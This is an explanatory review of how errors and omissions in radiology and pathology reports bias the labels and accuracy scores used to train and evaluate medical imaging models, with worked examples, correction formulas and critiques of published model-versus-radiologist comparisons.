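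Labelling a scan normal or abnormal is easier than labelling specific findings because one reported abnormality is enough. If a radiologist mentions a patient's tumour but not a small old bleed, the label "abnormal" is still right, but "no haemorrhage" is wrong. The result is still far better than in Olatunji and colleagues' chest radiograph study, where agreement was no better than chance. One reason may be that the same London team labelled the reports and the images, so both sets of labels reflect the same idea of what counts as normal. The reports are also longer, at about 112 words each, compared with 15 in a large chest radiograph collection.

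When a category had low sensitivity, the report usually didn't mention it. Wood and colleagues' explanations resemble those for chest radiographs. After tumour surgery, radiologists nearly always write whether the tumour has come back, but may summarise the effects of earlier radiotherapy as "otherwise stable intracranial appearances". They may mention slight brain shrinkage to a neurologist asking about dementia but not to a neurosurgeon asking about an aneurysm. The knee MRI reports in Kooklan's study similarly covered ligament tears well and joint fluid much less well.

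Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets*, then trained a text classifier on the hand-labelled reports and scored it against both report labels and image labels. For distinguishing normal from abnormal, its AUC was 0.991 against report labels and 0.973 against image labels. For masses it did about equally well on both (0.977 and 0.982). Its AUC was lower against image labels for atrophy (0.937, down from 0.970), encephalomalacia, which is permanent tissue damage (0.922, down from 0.977), and vascular abnormalities (0.883, down from 0.956).

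These drops may understate the problem. Each category's test set had 100 examinations, about half of them with the finding. To get that balance, the team probably chose examinations by their report labels, so the positive half would mostly be examinations where radiologists had mentioned the finding.

Long reports are also harder to label. In the 2020 study, a neurologist with ten years' experience and six months' training from the team recognised only 77.2% of the abnormal reports. A third-year radiology trainee with the same training had an average sensitivity of 64.4% across the twelve categories. A classifier trained on the neurologist's labels had an F1 of 75.8%, compared with 90.3% for one trained on a neuroradiologist's labels.

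An MRI examination consists of several sequences, which are sets of images that each show tissue differently. The report covers all of them, but a model may receive only some. Wood and colleagues found that when neuroradiologists saw only the two most common sequences, their classification of the scan as normal or abnormal matched the full examination in 97.8% of cases. However, tiny bleeds are sometimes visible only on other sequences, so a label of "haemorrhage" can be correct even when the images the model receives don't show the bleed.

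### Pathology

This mismatch is routine in pathology. A surgeon may remove several pieces of tissue, called parts. The laboratory cuts each part into blocks, then cuts the blocks into thin slices for glass slides. Most slides get a standard stain, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which shows the shapes of cells and tissue. Others get antibody stains that reveal particular proteins, and the laboratory may also run genetic tests. The pathologist writes one report based on all the slides and tests.

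One pathology label can cover many slides. *Morphology signal in whole slide image foundation models can automatically triage slides* (2026) describes 35 ovarian cancer patients with 1,068 slides, about 30 per patient, and notes that reports usually record cancer for a part and not for a slide. If a part yields ten slides and only one contains a tumour, the report correctly records cancer, but a developer who gives that label to all ten slides creates nine false positives. With chest radiographs, by contrast, omissions mainly create false negatives.

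*PathAlign* (2024) already described this as an obstacle to pairing slides with text. The model in *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025) takes one H&E slide per case but was trained on reports that often refer to several slides and stains. A filter meant to keep only single-slide cases let some others through, so part of the training text described tissue that was not in the image. *Paired Uterine Whole-Slide Images and Pathology Reports for Multimodal Computational Pathology* (2026) was stricter and paired a slide with text only when the match could be established. Otherwise it kept the report for the case as a whole.

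No study of slide-level models appears to have measured how often a report describes tissue that is not on the given slide. Lucassen, van de Luijtgaarden and colleagues (2025) came closest in *On the Importance of Text Preprocessing for Multimodal Representation Learning*. In reports on 19,636 moles and melanomas from Utrecht, they separated the sentences that describe the H&E slides from everything else, such as the patient's history and the results of other stains. On average, 25.3% of the words in reports on common moles did not describe the H&E slides, compared with 43.0% in reports on other lesions.

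The team trained one model on full reports and another on the H&E sentences alone. A pathologist who saw only the slides then judged both models' reports on 50 cases without knowing who or what wrote them. The model trained on full reports made an average of 3.0 statements per report that nobody could verify from the slides, and the other model made none. The two models made similar numbers of factual errors (1.9 and 1.7 per report). The pathologist also counted 0.7 factual errors per original report, which shows how far two pathologists can differ on the same tissue.

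These models received all the H&E slides of a case. A model that receives only one slide would have the same problem, and the report might also describe slides the model did not receive.

Filtering the text also made it harder to match reports to cases. The team tested how well each model could pick the right report for a case from among 1,970. The model trained on full reports typically ranked the right one 31st when the candidates were full reports. When the candidates contained only the H&E sentences, both models ranked it about 60th. The extra text evidently helps to identify a case even though it does not describe the slides. A benchmark based on this kind of matching would therefore favour the model that invents unverifiable statements.

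Pathologists also leave many features unmentioned. *One state, many questions* (2026) used a language model to extract 17 items from each of 8,138 cancer reports, with a quotation to support each value. The tumour's grade (how abnormal the cells look) appeared in 67% of reports, necrosis (dead tissue) in 20% and the rate of cell division in 12%. The extraction was reliable, as a second language model that read 320 of the reports contradicted the first in only 8 of 1,100 comparisons. The team wrote questions only about features that a report mentioned, so its accuracy figures apply only to those features.

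Scoring a model's wording against the original report also distorts evaluation. *CLASP* (2026) used BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words two texts share. Typical text drawn from 30 random reports from the same hospital scored 0.135, higher than the 0.113 for text drawn from the 30 reports whose findings best matched the slide. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the slide 92.4% of the time, so a model can raise its score by recognising the hospital and copying its format.

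### What makes a report a better or worse source of labels

Reports are most useful when radiologists address a finding every time, whether or not it is present. How often they do so depends on the finding and the type of examination. The table gives the share of reports from Anhui Provincial Hospital for which Li and colleagues' labelling gave no clear answer.

| Finding | Chest CT | Abdominal CT |
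|---|---|---|
| Lymphadenopathy | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Pleural effusion | 1.2% | 32.4% |
| Cardiomegaly | 77.7% | 63.6% |
| Atelectasis | 83.9% | 65.6% |
| Coronary calcification | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| Hiatal hernia | 92.2% | 82.0% |

So few of these chest CT reports leave out effusions that a developer hardly needs a rule for labeling the ones that do, but the same rule would decide a third of the effusion labels on the abdominal CTs. Standard wording probably explains much of this difference. In CT-RATE, 59% of the sentences in the validation reports appear word for word in at least 50 training reports, and radiologists explicitly ruled out an effusion in more than half of the training scans. Radiologists can easily leave a stock sentence in by mistake, so a template sentence that rules out a finding may deserve less trust than one written for the patient.

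Labels are also better when the finding is what the clinician asked about, or would change the treatment, and when radiologists agree on what counts as normal. Labels for stroke should therefore be better than labels for slight shrinkage of the brain, which often meets neither condition. Local conventions also matter. When Li and colleagues applied their Merlin-trained model to abdominal CT scans from Anhui, its AUC was 0.705. Adjusting the model for differences in the images raised the AUC only to 0.714, while fitting a new final layer to labels from local reports raised it to 0.768 and full retraining raised it to 0.821. Some of that gain may reflect local reporting habits, as with the scanner adjustment in Kooklan's study.

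A report is better ground truth when it covers the same material as the model's input. Some pathologists help by naming the block in which they found cancer. *Morphology signal in whole slide image foundation models can automatically triage slides* reports block-level labels for the lymph nodes of 199 patients with head and neck cancer, which gave 3,960 slides more precise labels than the rest of the collection.

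## How do errors in the answer key change a measured accuracy?

A wrong label makes a correct answer count as wrong, and makes a wrong answer count as correct if it matches the label. The size and direction of the resulting bias in measured accuracy depend mainly on whether the model and the labels are wrong on the same images.

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have worked on this problem since the 1960s, because their reference tests are rarely perfect either. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) calls sensitivity or specificity measured against an imperfect reference "apparent", to distinguish it from the true value.

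### When the errors are unrelated

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have a finding. The labels have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, so they record 120 of the 200 cases and wrongly mark 40 of the 800 patients without the finding as positive. The model's true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. If its errors are independent of the label errors, it detects 90% of cases whether or not the label records them, and it gives a false alarm for 10% of patients without the finding whether or not their label is wrong.

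| Patients | Number | Model answers "present" | Model answers "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present, label "present" | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Finding present, label "absent" | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Finding absent, label "present" | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Finding absent, label "absent" | 760 | 76 | 684 |

The labels are positive for 160 patients, and the model flags 112 of them, so its measured sensitivity is 112/160 = 0.70. The labels are negative for the other 840, and the model calls 692 of them negative, so its measured specificity is 692/840 = 0.82. Its measured accuracy is (112 + 692)/1,000 = 0.804, although its true accuracy is 0.90. The model and the labels disagree on 196 patients, and the model is right about 108 of them.

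The same steps give a general formula. Let π be the prevalence (the share of patients with the finding), Se and Sp the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and s and c the labels' sensitivity and specificity.

measured sensitivity = [ π·s·Se + (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − Sp) ] / [ π·s + (1 − π)(1 − c) ]

measured specificity = [ (1 − π)·c·Sp + π(1 − s)(1 − Se) ] / [ (1 − π)·c + π(1 − s) ]

Measured sensitivity is therefore a weighted average of the model's true sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. The weight on true sensitivity is the share of positive labels that are correct, here 120/160 = 0.75, so measured sensitivity is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. A model that does better than chance has a higher sensitivity than false-alarm rate, so label errors that are independent of the model's errors always make it look worse than it is.

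### How the wrong model wins

We can score three other programs on the same 1,000 patients. One is always right, one reproduces the labels exactly, and one answers "absent" every time.

| Model | True accuracy | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
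| Copies the labels | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always answers "absent" | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The copy of the answer key misses 80 of the 200 cases but gets a perfect score because the key contains the same errors. The model with a true accuracy of 0.90 ranks last, below a program that does not use the image.

The program that always answers "absent" scores well because detecting real cases adds little to measured accuracy. When a model detects one more real case, it gains a point if the label is positive, which happens 60% of the time, and loses a point otherwise. The average gain is a fifth of what it would be with correct labels. If reports mention fewer than half of the real cases, a model's measured accuracy falls as it gets better at finding them.

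Enlarged hearts in the Stanford test set are such a case, because the impressions omitted two-thirds of those the panel saw. Against the impression labels, a model that agreed with the panel on all 500 studies would score 77%, while a program that never reported an enlarged heart would score 87%.

AUC is more robust to label errors. If errors are independent, label errors multiply the distance between every model's AUC and 0.5 by the same factor, which is the share of positive labels that are correct plus the share of negative labels that are correct, minus 1. In the example, the factor is 0.75 + 0.90 − 1, or about 0.65, so a true AUC of 0.95 is measured as about 0.79. All scores are too low, but the models stay in the right order.

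### Why the errors are usually shared

A model's errors are most clearly not independent of the answer key's errors when the training and test labels come from the same reports, because the model learns to leave out what the test labels also leave out. According to Rafferty and Rajan, developers often test models only against the automated labels of the dataset they trained on.

Even a model trained without reports can make the same errors as the labels, because some cases are harder for both physicians and models. Suppose 100 patients have a severe form of a finding and 100 have a mild form. Reports mention 90 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. The model detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, so its true sensitivity is 0.775. Among the 110 cases mentioned in reports, it detects about 97, so its measured sensitivity is 0.89. The measured value is too high because the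 answer key contains mostly severe cases, which are easier to detect.

However, a model trained on faulty labels does not always reproduce their errors. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves that if label errors affect every image with the same probability, below one half, a classifier that predicts the faulty labels as well as possible also predicts the true labels as well as possible. Such a model is more accurate than its training labels, and a test against similar labels will underestimate its accuracy. Real models probably fall somewhere between this case and reproducing the errors in full.

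Label errors can therefore bias a measurement in either direction. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) calculates best and worst cases by letting the errors of model and labels overlap as much or as little as possible. For the model with a true sensitivity of 0.90, the same calculation gives a measured sensitivity between 0.63 and 1.00 and a measured accuracy between 0.78 and 0.90. The model therefore cannot score higher than the copy on accuracy, however the errors overlap.

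How much errors in the answer key bias a comparison between models depends on whether one model shares more of those errors than the other. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found fairly limited bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities in realistic settings. The bias was strong only when one test's errors correlated strongly with those of the reference and the other's did not. Comparing a model trained on a hospital's reports with one trained elsewhere, or with a radiologist reading only the image, comes close to that situation.

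Fytas and colleagues found signs of it in Cambridge. They fine-tuned several vision-language models on about 13,000 of the hospital's radiographs, using labels that a program had extracted from the reports. They then scored the models on 650 other studies, against both report labels and image-read labels. The model that ranked first for atelectasis against the report labels ranked ninth against the image-read labels. For the fine-tuned models, the two atelectasis rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 means the same order). For effusion, the two rankings of all the models were nearly identical, with a correlation of about 0.96. Independent errors in the report labels would have lowered every AUC but, apart from chance, would not have changed the order. Some of the reordering was due to chance, because the fine-tuned models had similar scores.

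In Cambridge, the models scored higher on average against the image-read labels than against the report labels, although most of them had learned from reports. This is the opposite of what shared errors would suggest. Mean AUC for consolidation was 0.77 with the image-read labels and 0.71 with the report labels, and for lung opacity it was 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.74. Fytas and colleagues attribute the difference to the models detecting what is visible, while the reports also reflect the patient's history.

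*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports a study in which 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee radiographs for arthritis with and without help from a classifier. The classifier had trained on labels from the same public repository that supplied the answer key, and the errors they shared affected the results. If the repository and the classifier both missed a case, a student who trusted the classifier scored a point and a student who spotted the arthritis lost one. The classifier's help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% against the repository labels. Against a new panel's readings, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance.

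That comparison is limited because the second pair of figures covers only the 27 images that the panel considered clear. The panel, one radiologist and two trainees, also agreed poorly before discussion (a kappa of 0.38 on whether arthritis was present). The repository's labels did not come from routine reports, but errors in report-derived labels would affect measured accuracy in the same way.

Errors that a test shares with its answer key could make the test look more informative than it is, as a study of chest CT for COVID-19 illustrates. Early in the pandemic, Ai and colleagues reported that CT flagged 96.5% of patients with a positive PCR test, and hospitals adopted CT screening partly on that basis. CT also flagged about three-quarters of patients with a negative PCR test. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) assumes that PCR detects 90% of infections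 and never gives a false positive. Under those assumptions, the CT results are compatible with CT readings being unrelated to infection, with 87.5% of both infected and uninfected patients flagged. This would require CT to have missed more than 90% of the infections that PCR missed, which is an extreme overlap, but the data cannot rule it out.

Obradović and Ziegler also constructed an example of a test that meets the World Health Organization's thresholds for rapid COVID-19 tests (80% apparent sensitivity and 97% apparent specificity) but might still be useless. This example is less worrying in practice because it requires about 98% of the people in the study to be infected.

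### Rare findings

The next table varies only how common the finding is, using the labels (0.60 and 0.95) and the model (0.90 and 0.90) from the first example, with independent errors.

| Prevalence | Share of positive labels that are correct | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.89 |

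At a prevalence of 2%, the labels correctly mark 12 patients in 1,000 as positive and wrongly mark 49, so measured sensitivity mostly reflects how often the model flags patients without the finding. A good model then appears to miss three-quarters of the cases. Measured specificity gets closer to its true value as the finding gets rarer, because the reports have fewer real cases to omit.

For rare findings, a small rate of false positive labels distorts measured accuracy more than a large rate of omissions. Chavoshi and colleagues simulated a perfect model at a prevalence of 10%, with labels that caught every case but had a specificity of 90%. The model's measured sensitivity was about 53%. (Their abstract attributes this figure to a label specificity of 95%, which would give 69%.) In another simulation, the model had a true sensitivity of 95%. Once label specificity fell below 95%, its measured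 sensitivity was too low even when its errors overlapped with the label errors as favourably as possible. A labeler that misreads a few percent of the sentences ruling out a pneumothorax has this effect.

Gruber and colleagues show in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) that the bias from wrong labels grows as the classes become less balanced, and that a larger sample does not reduce it. Collecting more test images therefore only narrows the confidence interval around a biased accuracy.

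Label errors also lower the measured AUC. With the labels in the table's last row, a model with a true AUC of 0.95 would have a measured AUC of about 0.58, barely better than guessing. Developers often choose AUC for rare findings because prevalence does not affect it, but that is true only if the labels are correct.

### Counting silence as absence

Datasets that convert "unmentioned" to "absent" turn omissions into false negative labels. Suppose these are the only errors, so the 40 false positive labels in the first example disappear. The model then flags 108 of the 120 patients with positive labels, and its measured sensitivity is 0.90, the true value. Its measured specificity is (720 + 8)/880 = 0.83, because the 72 real cases that it detects but the reports omitted count as false alarms.

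Measured sensitivity can be too high when a test and its reference share errors. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example with 20% prevalence and a reference test that misses half of all cases but never gives a false positive. The test under study has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. If its errors are independent of the reference's, its measured sensitivity is still 80%, but its measured specificity falls to 82%. If the two tests' results are moderately correlated among the sick (0.4), its measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

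Positive predictive value, the share of a model's flags that are right, is easier to interpret. *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation*, a genetics paper that deals with the same kind of incomplete list of positives, shows that counting unlabelled cases as negative always makes this value too low and negative predictive value too high, however the errors overlap. In the worked example, the model flags 260 patients. Of these, 180 have the finding, so the true positive predictive value is 0.69, but only 108 have a positive label, so the measured value is 0.42.

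Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, warn that accuracy estimates from positive-unlabeled data can be far off. To correct them, a developer needs to know what share of the patients with negative labels have the finding. In the example, it is 80 of 880, or 9%. If omission is random, the model misses 10% of these patients, and those misses are counted as correct negatives in the measured specificity of 0.827. Removing them and dividing by the 91% who are healthy gives the true specificity, (0.827 − 0.09 × 0.10)/0.91 = 0.90.

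Omission is probably not random, though, as the test by Kobayashi and colleagues indicated for enlarged hearts. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* gives a way to estimate the share of hidden positives without assuming random omission, but we cannot tell from that share which images are the hidden positives or whether the model finds them.

### When omissions are more common in some patients

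Suppose the labels record 40% of enlarged hearts in intensive care patients and 80% in outpatients. In both groups, the labels have a specificity of 0.95 and 20% of patients have an enlarged heart. One model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in both groups, and its errors are independent of the label errors. A second model reproduces the labels exactly.

| | Intensive care | Outpatients |
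|---|---|---|
| Equally good model: true sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Equally good model: measured sensitivity | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Equally good model: measured specificity | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Copy of the labels: true sensitivity | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Copy of the labels: measured sensitivity | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A fairness audit using these labels would report a nonexistent gap for the first model and pass the second, even though the second misses three in five enlarged hearts in intensive care.

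Real labels do vary this much between groups. In Oakden-Rayner's check of the MURA labels, they had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 90% for forearms, compared with 82% and 64% for shoulders. If 40% of the studies in each group were abnormal, a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in both groups would have a measured sensitivity of 0.73 on forearms and 0.58 on shoulders. The forearm figures are rough because they come from only 45 studies.

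Patient groups can differ in the same way if, for example, radiologists mention a finding less often in older patients because they consider it normal at that age. Rafferty and Rajan found that classifiers performed worse for under-represented age and sex groups in the public datasets. They measured performance against the datasets' own labels, so the differences could come from the models, the labels or both.

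### What can be recovered

If a developer knows the labels' error rates, and the labels' errors are independent of the model's, they can calculate the model's true performance with simple arithmetic. Staquet and colleagues published the usual formulas in 1981, and an older method by Gart and Buck is equivalent.

true sensitivity = (c × all flagged − flagged with a negative label) / (positive labels − (1 − c) × all patients)

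true specificity = (s × all passed − passed with a positive label) / (s × all patients − positive labels)

In the worked example, the model flags 260 patients, 148 of whom have negative labels, so its true sensitivity is (0.95 × 260 − 148)/(160 − 50) = 99/110 = 0.90. It does not flag the other 740, 48 of whom have positive labels, so its true specificity is (0.60 × 740 − 48)/(600 − 160) = 396/440 = 0.90.

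The first formula uses only the labels' specificity, and the second uses only their sensitivity. A developer who knows the omission rate can therefore correct the model's specificity but not its sensitivity. Small errors in the assumed label specificity also cause large changes in the model's corrected sensitivity. If the developer assumes a label specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.95, the model's sensitivity comes out at 0.80. At 0.93 it comes out at 1.04, which is impossible.

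Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, 2021) tested the method in simulations. It worked well when errors were independent, but could return impossible values when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. When errors were dependent, it failed unless the dependence was slight. They also applied it to real data on a cell test for precancerous changes, with biopsy as the imperfect reference, and it raised the test's estimated sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.89. The higher figure depends on the independence assumption, which the data cannot confirm.

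For the model that copies the labels, the formula gives a sensitivity of 1.38, which is impossible, so the reader can tell that something is wrong. But shared errors can also produce a plausible number. In the typhoid example, the reference never gives false positives, so the correction leaves the measured sensitivity at 96%, although the true value is 80%.

Obradović avoids the independence assumption and calculates the range of values the data allow. In the worked example, the model and the labels are both positive for 112 patients. At most 40 of the positive labels are false, so the model has found at least 72 of the 200 real cases. It has found at most 192, which is all 112 plus the 80 omitted cases. Its true sensitivity is therefore between 0.36 and 0.96. Its true specificity is between 0.765 and 0.915, and its true accuracy is between 0.68 and 0.92.

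Knowing how the test's errors relate to the reference's errors can narrow the range. Obradović defines a "tendency to wrongly agree", where the test is more likely than not to repeat the reference's mistakes. This may be a reasonable assumption for a model trained on the same hospital's reports, and it lowers the highest possible sensitivity in the example from 0.96 to 0.66. But it would be seriously wrong for the model in the example, whose sensitivity of 0.90 is above that limit.

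If the label error rates are only roughly known, the method combines the ranges for all plausible rates. If label sensitivity is between 0.50 and 0.70 and label specificity is still 0.95, the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.96.

The range of possible true values is much narrower when the reference misses 10% of cases than when it misses 40%. For a rapid COVID-19 test with an apparent false negative rate of 15.4%, Obradović assumed that PCR, the reference, misses 10% of infections and gives no false positives, and found a true rate between 20% and 23.9%.

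Latent class models treat the patient's true condition as unknown and estimate it together with the error rates of several tests. A model and one set of labels produce four combinations of answers, whose shares add up to 1, so they provide only three numbers for estimating five unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities). Shared errors add more unknowns. A third source of answers raises the count to seven numbers, which matches the number of unknowns only if all errors are independent. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* makes the same point about three test results and solves the problem by adding assumptions, such as a reference with no false positives.

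In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, latent class models that wrongly assumed independence gave biased estimates, and the bias grew with the strength of the dependence. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that some wrong assumptions make these models overstate accuracy.

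Comparing several labelers can expose errors in extracting labels from reports, because a rule-based program, a trained classifier and a large language model may each misread different sentences. It does not reveal findings the radiologist left out, because all three read the same report. If the report omits an enlarged heart, all three will agree that it mentions none, and a latent class model that assumes their errors are independent will treat this agreement as strong evidence that the heart is normal.

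## What do published comparisons of models with radiologists show?

Several teams have reported that a model matches or beats radiologists at reading medical images. Most of them took the correct answers from reports, so they measured how often the model and the radiologists agreed with the physician who wrote the report, or with the software that converted it into labels. A few teams instead asked radiologists to judge reports against the image without telling them which ones a model had written. Those comparisons are more informative, and in them most models did worse than the physicians.

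### MedGemma against three residents

Pal and colleagues tested three radiology residents (physicians still training in the specialty) on ReXVQA questions about 200 randomly sampled cases. The residents picked the stored answer 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27% of the time, compared with 83.84% for MedGemma, a medical model from Google. Pal and colleagues call this the first time that AI has consistently exceeded experts at interpreting chest X-rays.

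The reported percentages fit 198 questions, not 200, so MedGemma got 166 right and the best resident 153. Pal and colleagues give no confidence interval for this 13-question lead. If MedGemma and the resident made their mistakes independently, two equally good readers would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. The result is stronger if they tended to miss the same questions, but the published figures don't show whether they did. The claim also refers to experts, and residents are not yet experts.

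The answer key is a bigger problem, because GPT-4o wrote it from the reports of radiologists who usually had the patient's history and earlier films, and the residents had neither. About a fifth of the questions are about the likely diagnosis, which often depends on the patient's history. MedGemma didn't have the history either, but it had trained on radiographs paired with reports, so it had learned which conclusions radiologists tend to write.

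Between 36.5% and 37.9% of the questions, depending on the part of the dataset, ask which finding is absent, and some of these probably still have more than one valid answer. A resident who sees two absent findings among the four options has to guess which one the radiologist named. A model trained on reports can guess better because it has learned which findings radiologists usually rule out.

The scores of other models suggest that the absence questions can be answered with less information from the image. On the full test set, the small general-purpose model Phi-3.5 got 79.5% of the absence questions right but only 36.4% of those about which finding is present. Eagle2, another general-purpose model, scored 86.3% on absence and 53.8% on presence, compared with 85.0% and 85.2% for MedGemma. Pal and colleagues did not test any model without the image, so it is unclear how many questions can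 be answered from the wording alone.

The ranking would reverse if seven of the 198 answers in the key were wrong and, on each of them, the best resident had read the film correctly while MedGemma matched the key. Correcting those answers would give the resident 160 points and MedGemma 159. The team's checks found few faulty questions, so seven such errors may be too many to expect, but the checks could not detect omissions. The residents also agreed with one another more than with any of the models. This could be because they saw things that the key left out, but it could equally be because they share habits from their training.

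The study therefore supports only the claim that MedGemma predicted the stored answers better than three trainees did. These scores don't establish whether it reads films better than they do. The best resident's answers differed from the stored ones on only 45 questions, so a panel of radiologists could find out with little work by reviewing those images.

### Does the model use the image?

A model can score well on such a test without looking at the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems with downloadable weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. The questions came in three groups:

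- 452 questions asked about a finding whose location a radiologist had marked on the film. The finding was present every time.
- 1,400 questions used labels that software had extracted from MIMIC-CXR reports. The answer was "yes" to 650 and "no" to 750.
- 696 questions asked whether a sentence from a report described the film. In 576 of them, the sentence contained a planted error.

One of the systems, a version of MedGemma, received the questions without the images. It scored 55.3% overall, ahead of two systems that did receive the images (47.9% and 46.6%). On the 452 questions where every finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it answered "yes" to nearly every question about whether a finding was present. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100% on those questions. On the 1,400 questions with mixed answers, it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering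 "no".

Lotfinia and colleagues used an image swap to test which systems' answers depend on the film. They took each question that a system had answered correctly and asked it again with another patient's film. In one version, the new film had the same label, so the answer should stay the same, and in the other it had the opposite label, so the answer should change. For example, a system that correctly detects an effusion should still answer "yes" when given another patient's film with an effusion, and "no" when given a film whose report ruled one out.

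Both swaps are necessary because a system that changes its answer at random whenever the film changes would appear to read the film if tested with the second swap alone. The relevant measure is how much more often the system changes its answer when the label changes than when the label stays the same.

| System | Accuracy on all questions | Changed a correct answer, same label | Changed a correct answer, opposite label | Difference |
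|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |

(The difference for Gemma is slightly smaller than the subtraction gives, because it covers only the questions that the system answered every time.)

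LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question regardless of the film. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. Gemma, Qwen and the small MedGemma used the image, but each left about half of its correct answers unchanged when the new film called for the opposite answer. An image classifier that received no question did best, with a difference of 41.8. In a repeat of the test on CheXpert, all eight systems fell into the same groups.

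The labels in this test come from reports too, so even a perfect reader would score below 100. The difference equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement films. By the same formula, the two radiologists who read 200 of the original films for the team would score 72 and 64. The comparison is rough because the films differ, but label errors explain only part of the gap between 31 and 100.

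Removing the image is a simpler test, but the result is hard to interpret. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every film with random noise or a photograph of a cat, Gemma, Qwen and the small MedGemma said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no".

The team also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. The three systems then changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers, and fewer when a same-sized box covered another part of the film. Under the same masks, one radiologist changed 38.4% of correct answers and another 13.3%, so the test doesn't separate the systems from physicians. The radiologists presumably kept most of their correct answers because signs of a finding often extend beyond the marked box.

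### The same systems against radiologists

The two board-certified radiologists read 200 films, half with the finding in question and half without, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%, and each scored lower than both radiologists by a statistically significant margin. The systems that used the image found most of the abnormalities but also reported the finding on 40% to 49% of the films labelled as not having it.

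This result is more reliable than the one for ReXVQA, even though half the answer key came from software reading reports. At least three of the eight systems had trained on MIMIC-CXR, the source of the questions, so errors they shared with the key should have raised their scores and not the radiologists'. The two radiologists gave the same answer on only 81% of the films, so a score in the mid-80s may be close to the highest this key allows. The systems had one disadvantage, as they received the films at 224 × 224 pixels while the radiologists saw them at 512 × 512. All eight were open-weight, so the result doesn't show how the strongest commercial models would do.

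The ranking flips on a second set of 80 films, all of which show the finding. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time, and the text-only MedGemma scored 83.8%. A team using only this set could have reported that a model without access to the films had outperformed three radiologists.

### Scoring a generated report against the original

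Many models write a whole report, and developers usually score it by comparing its text with the radiologist's. The leaderboard *ReXrank* uses eight such measures. Some count shared words or phrases. One, SembScore, uses CheXbert to extract 14 findings from both texts and compares the two lists. Two others use a language model to list the errors.

The error list comes from categories that radiologists have also used when grading by hand. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) describes these categories for RadEval, a collection in which experts counted the errors in three candidate reports for each of 148 chest X-rays. A seventh category covers poor writing. The right-hand column below gives one way a correct report could still be marked with each of the other six errors.

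| Error category in RadEval | How a correct report can earn it |
|---|---|
| False prediction of a finding | The finding is on the film and the radiologist left it out |
| Omission of a finding | The radiologist knew of it from the history, and the film doesn't show it |
| Wrong location | The radiologist wrote down the wrong side |
| Wrong severity | The radiologist draws the line between "mild" and "moderate" elsewhere |
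| Comparison that the original doesn't make | The radiologist saw the change and didn't mention it |
| Omission of a change since an earlier study | The model received only today's film |

In the invented intensive-care report from earlier, the radiologist described a breathing tube and a small effusion but not the patient's obviously enlarged heart. If one model mentions all three and another mentions only the tube and the effusion, scoring them against findings extracted from the original report gives the first model a precision of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80, and the second 1.00 on both.

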